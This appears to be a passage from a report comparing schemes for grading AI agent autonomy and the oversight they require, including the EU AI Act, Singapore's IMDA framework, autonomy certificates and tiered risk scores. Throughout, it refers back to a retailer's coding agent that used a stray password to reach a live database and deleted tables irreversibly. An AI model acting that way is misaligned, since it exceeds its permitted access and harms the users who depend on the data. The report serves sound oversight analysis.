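A regulator, unlike a court, has to judge an agent before it causes any harm. Autonomy plays only a small role in that judgment under the European Union's AI law. Several schemes for agents either combine autonomy with other factors or base the amount of autonomy allowed on a prior risk assessment.

### Autonomy in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system partly as one designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". The phrase helps distinguish AI from ordinary software, but the Act does not number or describe any levels.

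The Act's duties for high-risk systems depend mainly on what a system is for. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products is also high-risk. A tool that ranks job applicants would face these duties even if a recruiter made every decision. Tidying a shop's database is not a listed use, so the retailer's coding agent would not face them even if it ran unattended on the live database.

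An agent's use is easier to verify than its autonomy level, and an engineer cannot change the use halfway through a task. But a coding agent can do almost anything on a computer, so its stated use may reveal little about what it could damage.

For high-risk systems, the level of autonomy affects how much human oversight the law requires. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight must suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of its use. The supplier can build the oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to put in place. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware that they may trust it too much, override it and stop it safely.

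Article 14 contains no method for measuring autonomy. If it had applied to the retailer's agent, the required stop button would probably have been used too late to save the tables. The requirement that people can interpret the output would have been more useful, because an approval screen that doesn't show which database a command affects would be hard to defend.

These duties have not started. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the start date for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI in regulated products, the duties start on 2 August 2028. Most systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly. A developer that updates its agent every few weeks could soon lose this exemption, depending on which updates count as significant.

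The amendment also lists technology codes for the kinds of AI an assessment body is competent to check. "Agentic AI" shares one code with other emerging technologies, so an agent that asks for approval before every step falls under the same code as one that never asks.

### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore comes closer to an official grading of agents. In January 2026 it launched guidance for organisations that deploy agents, according to the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, published a revised version, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), in May.

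IMDA separates an agent's autonomy from its "action-space", which is the range of actions that its tools and permissions allow. This is close to reach. Autonomy depends on how detailed the agent's instructions are and how much a person is involved. IMDA adapts Feng and colleagues' user roles into four degrees of involvement:

- The agent proposes, and a person reviews and approves every action.
- The agent and the person work together, with approval at significant steps such as writing to a database.
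- The agent does the work, and a person approves only critical steps such as deleting a database.
- The agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

IMDA treats an agent's degree of autonomy as one factor in how likely the agent is to go wrong, along with the complexity of the task and the system. Other factors affect how bad the result would be, including whether the agent can change data or only read it, how sensitive the data is, and whether anyone can reverse the agent's actions. IMDA does not attach a fixed set of controls to each degree of autonomy.

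This division fits the earlier calculation of expected harm, in which approval lowered the probability of a wrong deletion and the scratch copy reduced the harm it would cause. However, IMDA gives no weights for the factors, so two companies could reach different conclusions about the same agent.

IMDA recommends requiring human approval before irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, and when an agent enters a database outside the scope of its work. The deletion case involved both. IMDA also wants companies to track how often their staff reject an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. It treats a low rejection rate as a possible sign of careless approval, though the rate is as ambiguous as it was for Claude Code.

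IMDA prefers access controls to written instructions, which a model may not follow. It also recommends denying an action by default when the human supervisor cannot be reached. That default would have been useful in the tests where Anthropic's models ran with nobody available to answer.

Dayos, a business automation software company in IMDA's case studies, decides how much autonomy to allow only after it has assessed the risk. It uses an agent for internal IT requests, and scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles the lowest-risk 60% of requests without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For the next 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include changes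 to live systems and security settings.

Under Dayos's rules, an agent could not delete tables from a live database without a backup, even with approval, but it could delete invented data from a scratch copy on its own. Scoring still requires judgment. Dayos puts password resets in the lowest tier because it considers them minor and reversible, but an impostor who obtained a new password could do lasting damage before anyone noticed.

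### Levels that determine who signs off

A company can also use levels to decide how much scrutiny an agent gets. According to IMDA, the pharmaceutical company MSD sorts its agents into five levels of agency based on their permissions, data and human oversight. Agents at low levels get a quick review, while those at high levels go to MSD's technology architects and may need testing. MSD is also building software to enforce its policies while agents run, and will not enable the higher levels until that software is ready.

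In *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, Reavis (2026) suggests a similar system for companies in general. Reavis, who runs the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, offers it for discussion rather than as a finished standard. His scale has six levels. At level 0 the AI only gives information, at level 1 a person approves each action, and at level 2 a person approves a whole plan. At level 3 the agent acts alone within set boundaries, and at level 4 people watch for anomalies. At level 5 the agent can set its own goals, and Reavis considers this level unsuitable for any business today.

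The manager responsible for a business area could authorise a level 1 agent, but a level 4 agent would need approval from senior executives. A company might review the level 1 agent once a year and the level 4 agent every week. Anyone who wants to give an agent more autonomy would therefore have to justify it to more senior people.

Reavis acknowledges that autonomy alone does not determine risk. His organisation's existing risk score combines autonomy with the importance of the system, the agent's access permissions and how far the effects of a failure could spread. He suggests choosing controls for each combination of autonomy and capability. An agent that makes payments might need approval for each payment at level 1, and limits on amounts and suppliers at level 3.

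Reavis also argues that a policy restricting an agent to development systems is meaningless if the agent can still access live ones. The retailer made this mistake by leaving the password in the agent's working folder. Reavis does not say how an auditor would verify that an agent operates at its claimed level.

### How an autonomy certificate would work

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body should do this checking and issue an autonomy certificate, a digital document that sets the highest level at which an agent may operate. The process would have five steps:

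1. The developer gives the body a working agent, deployed privately for testing, and an "autonomy case". This is a reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher.
2. The body runs its own private tests to check the argument. It could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company.
3. If the agent passes, the body issues a certificate for that level. If it fails, the body asks the developer to revise the agent or the argument.
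4. The certificate goes into the agent's metadata, where other developers and other agents can read it.
5. If the agent's model, prompts, tools or environment change, the developer has to renew the certificate. A small change might need only a quick review.

The autonomy case is modelled on the safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe in particular conditions. Feng and colleagues suggest that an autonomy case could support a safety case. For example, a developer might argue that a level 3 agent is safe in a high-stakes setting because it will consult its user before acting. The strength of that argument depends on the quality of the information the user gets.

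A certificate could still help people choose what to test. Testers might concentrate on long-term planning for agents at levels 4 and 5, and on whether agents ask for help at the right time at levels 2 and 3. A certificate could also help developers who combine several agents. A group of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions, and level 5 agents might communicate too little for anyone to steer or audit them.

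Renewing the certificate after a change addresses part of the stability problem, but only if someone notices the change. Nobody knew that the stray password had changed the environment of the retailer's agent. It is also the developer who must renew the certificate, although the company that deploys the agent often connects new tools and writes some of its prompts. Unless that company has to report these changes, the certificate could describe a setup that no longer exists.

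A certificate with a maximum level of 5 does not restrict an agent, because the scale has no higher level. To get one, the developer of an agent that nobody can redirect would not need to prove anything about when the agent asks for approval. The only safeguard would be the certificate's warning to buyers that the agent may act alone.

### A test that measures the need for help

Feng and colleagues sketch an "assisted evaluation" to determine an agent's level. Testers choose a pass mark, such as completing 95% of the work correctly, and first have the agent attempt a set of tasks without a user's help. If it reaches the pass mark on all the main tasks, it is at level 5.

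If the agent fails, a user helps as a level 4 user would, for example by approving or rejecting actions. In later rounds the user does more, first giving advice (level 3) and then sharing the work (level 2), until the agent passes. The user records this help, and the testers use the record to assign the level. The user can be a person or another AI agent. Because grading a level 1 agent could take five rounds, testers can start at the level they expect and adjust from there.

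This procedure finds the least help an agent needs to succeed. Feng and colleagues instead define autonomy by how much user involvement a developer designed into the agent, which the procedure does not measure. The two can differ because a capable agent needs hardly any help, even if its developer built it to consult the user constantly.

The sketch does not specify whether the testers switch off that agent's approval prompts for the first round. If they do, the agent completes the tasks alone and gets level 5. If they leave the prompts on and nobody answers, it cannot act and fails. It then passes the next round as soon as a user clicks "approve", which gives it level 4. Either way, it gets a higher level than the low one that the definition implies.

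The opposite error occurs with an unreliable agent. Suppose a developer sells an agent to clean up databases overnight with nobody watching, and it deletes the wrong thing in one run out of 50. The agent gets level 5 if the pass mark is 95%, but at 99% it fails when working alone and gets a lower level because it needs help.

| Agent | Level its design implies | Level from the assisted evaluation |
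|---|---|---|
| Capable, asks before every step | Low | 5 or 4, depending on how testers handle the prompts |
| Capable, runs alone | 5 | 5 |
| Unreliable, runs alone | 5 | 4 or lower if the pass mark is high enough |

A regulator that used these results would watch the unreliable agent less closely than the capable one, even though both run alone. Replacing an agent's model with a better one could also raise the agent's level, even if its permissions and approval settings stayed the same.

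A test of designed involvement would keep the agent's settings as shipped and record which actions it takes when nobody responds. IMDA recommends a similar test, in which companies check before deployment whether an agent asks for approval when it should. Testers could tell the retailer's agent to delete a table, ignore its request for approval and see whether it deletes the table anyway. They would need to repeat the test for each setting that a customer can choose.

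The assisted evaluation might still be a useful measure of capability. If an agent does well alone and no better with help, a company has some evidence that removing the help would not make the agent less accurate. The company would still have to decide whether to allow the agent to act alone.

### Separating capability from permission

In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil present a scheme they designed for the company's internal reviews. It grades what an agent can do from C1 to C5 and, separately, what the company allows it to do from A1 to A5.

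| Grade | What the agent can do (C) | What the company allows (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns or return results when called | Carry out small tasks when a person calls on it |
| 2 | Reason well enough to advise people | Give advice only |
| 3 | Plan and complete a task that a person defines | Act under supervision |
| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work towards a goal | Work towards a goal within fixed limits, without supervision of each step |
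| 5 | Run a whole operation independently | Make decisions under policies set in advance |

An agent's capability limits how much autonomy it may be given, so a C3 agent can be at A3 at most. Capability alone does not justify that autonomy, so the company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, considering the possible impact, whether it could be reversed, and who would be accountable. If the risk is too high, the company considers a lower level. If it is too high even at A1, the company has to redesign the system.

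At A3, each action must have a person's approval, be reversible, or include a way to limit the damage. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that saves its changes to a version-control system, where programmers can restore the earlier code. An agent that sends commands to a chemical process lacks this protection.

ExxonMobil uses the scheme for two systems. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Its capability is C4, but the company runs it at A3 because unsupervised repairs could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who work through about 20,000 field reports a year. Its capability is C3, but the company limits it to giving advice, at A2, partly because nobody can reverse a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

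The retailer's coding agent would probably be C4. It could run on the live database at A3 if every command needed approval. Without that approval, A3 would require a backup or another way to limit the damage, and an engineer would still have to supervise. Running unattended would require A4, which the retailer should refuse for the live database but could reasonably allow for a scratch copy, where mistakes would do less damage.

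Its weakness is that it treats approval and reversibility as alternatives at A3. In the earlier example, the expected harm was $8,640 a run when approval was as unreliable as that of Anthropic's testers. With no approval but a good backup that cut the cost of a wrong deletion to $5,000, the expected harm would be $100 a run. Both arrangements could qualify for A3, although the first has over 80 times the expected harm.

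The scheme also leaves the hardest judgment, whether a risk is acceptable, to the company. Zheng and colleagues use ExxonMobil's existing questionnaire to decide this, and tell other organisations to use their own. A regulator that adopted the scheme would have to set the standard for acceptable risk itself, or companies would set their own.

### Twelve factors and three tiers

The TrustX framework by Liu and colleagues provides the scoring rules that Zheng and colleagues leave out. An assessor gives an agent 1, 2 or 3 points on each of twelve factors and separately assigns one of Feng and colleagues' five autonomy levels. The agent goes into the high-risk tier if it scores 3 on any factor or is at level 5. Otherwise, it goes into the medium tier if its highest score is 2 and the low tier if every score is 1.

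Liu and colleagues also calculate an average score, with 1.5 as the line between low and medium risk. The average never changes the result, because an agent that averages at least 1.5 must have at least one score above 1, which already rules out the low tier.

The table gives scores for the retailer's agent in three arrangements. In the second and third, it runs with nobody watching. The live database has no backup, and the scratch copy contains only invented data. The scores are a best reading of Liu and colleagues' descriptions of each factor.

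| Factor | Live database, every command approved | Live database, unattended | Scratch copy, unattended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Scope of decisions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chained actions | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Authority to act | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Systems within reach | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| People affected by a failure | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Memory | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reversibility | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Control over other agents | 1 | 1 | 1 |
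| Sensitivity of data | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Harm from combining data | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ways for data to leave | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 1.83 | 2.00 | 1.42 |
| Tier | High | High | High |
| Expected harm per run | $8,640 | $10,000 | $2 |

The extra factors correct the most serious mistake that a rule based only on autonomy would make. They put the agent on the live database in the high tier even when an engineer approves every command, because a wrong deletion is irreversible and affects customers. But the agent on the scratch copy is in the same tier only because nobody is watching it, even though its expected harm is thousands of times smaller. If an engineer watched it and could redirect it, it would no longer be at level 5 and would drop to the medium tier.

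The average puts the three arrangements in the right order, but it could hide one serious danger among eleven harmless scores. Liu and colleagues therefore argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one.

Their rule makes the high tier very large. Of the seven example agent types they score, four are high-risk, three medium and none low. Even a tool that only suggests the next line of code is medium, because it remembers the session and can see internal code. According to another part of the framework, such a tool should be in the low tier.

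The examples also show how much an agent's tier depends on the assessor. The typical agent that buys things and makes payments scores only 1 for its authority to act, although full authority to carry out transactions should score 3. Correcting that score would move the agent from the medium tier to the high tier. A tool that only advises people is in the high tier because it may handle medical or financial data.

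The framework has an extra checklist for coding agents, which includes access to live systems, leaked passwords and modes that bypass permissions. These items describe the deletion case very well, but ticking them does not change the tier. An assessor would still need to reflect them in the scores for the twelve factors.

### What more factors cost

With every extra factor, an assessor is more likely to make a mistake or a debatable choice. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, a 3 on any one factor puts an agent in the high tier, so extra factors also make a high rating more likely. Suppose an assessor has a 10% chance of giving a harmless agent a 3 on each factor, independently of the other scores. About 27% of harmless agents would end up in the high tier with three factors, and about 72% with twelve. Real scores are correlated, so the difference would probably be smaller, but a tier that contains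 most agents does little to help a regulator decide which to inspect first.

If a scheme has too few factors, a company can satisfy it without reducing the danger. The comparison below applies four of the schemes to the same three arrangements.

| Scheme | Live database, every command approved | Live database, unattended | Scratch copy, unattended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Level 1 or 4 | Level 5 | Level 5 |
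| Liu and colleagues | High | High | High |
| Zheng and colleagues | Could be allowed at A3 | Needs A4, probably refused | Needs A4, probably allowed |
| Dayos, as described by IMDA | Not allowed | Not allowed | Allowed |

Dayos's three questions separate the live database from the scratch copy better than Liu and colleagues' twelve factors do. But this is only one case, and a short list designed for IT requests could miss other dangers. An agent that only reads medical records, for example, can still leak them. Dayos's question about severity would cover a leak only if the assessor thought of it, while Liu and colleagues ask about sensitive data directly.

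A regulator could begin with a few questions about severity and reversibility and require a longer assessment only for agents that could do serious damage. An agent working on a scratch copy would then need almost no paperwork. The assessment would also have to check the agent's actual logins, because considering more factors cannot make up for wrong information about what the agent can access.

### Evidence that the schemes work

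The evidence for the grading schemes is mostly reasoning and examples. Feng and colleagues report no results from an assisted evaluation. Liu and colleagues based their factors on established risk frameworks, but their scores describe typical agents rather than real ones. They also acknowledge that assessors may interpret the factors differently. Zheng and colleagues describe two systems in use, which suggests that a large company can apply their scheme. They do not report how many mistakes either system made or whether a different permission level would have changed the number.

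The company examples have a similar gap. IMDA reports that Dayos replaced its old ticketing system in 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence costs, but not how often its agent handled a request wrongly. More than 60 companies commented on the first version of IMDA's framework, so its advice probably reflects what businesses find practical, but that isn't evidence that the advice prevents harm.

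Researchers could test whether assessors agree by giving the same 50 agents to several teams and comparing the grades. Zheng and colleagues plan to study how such judgments vary across applications. Testing whether the grades predict harm would take longer, because researchers would have to record each agent's mistakes, and the harm they caused, over months of use. They would also have to account for the controls that come with a high grade. If third-party checks and constant monitoring prevented most accidents among high-risk agents, those agents might cause no more harm than the others, and the grades would seem not to predict harm even though the scheme was working well.
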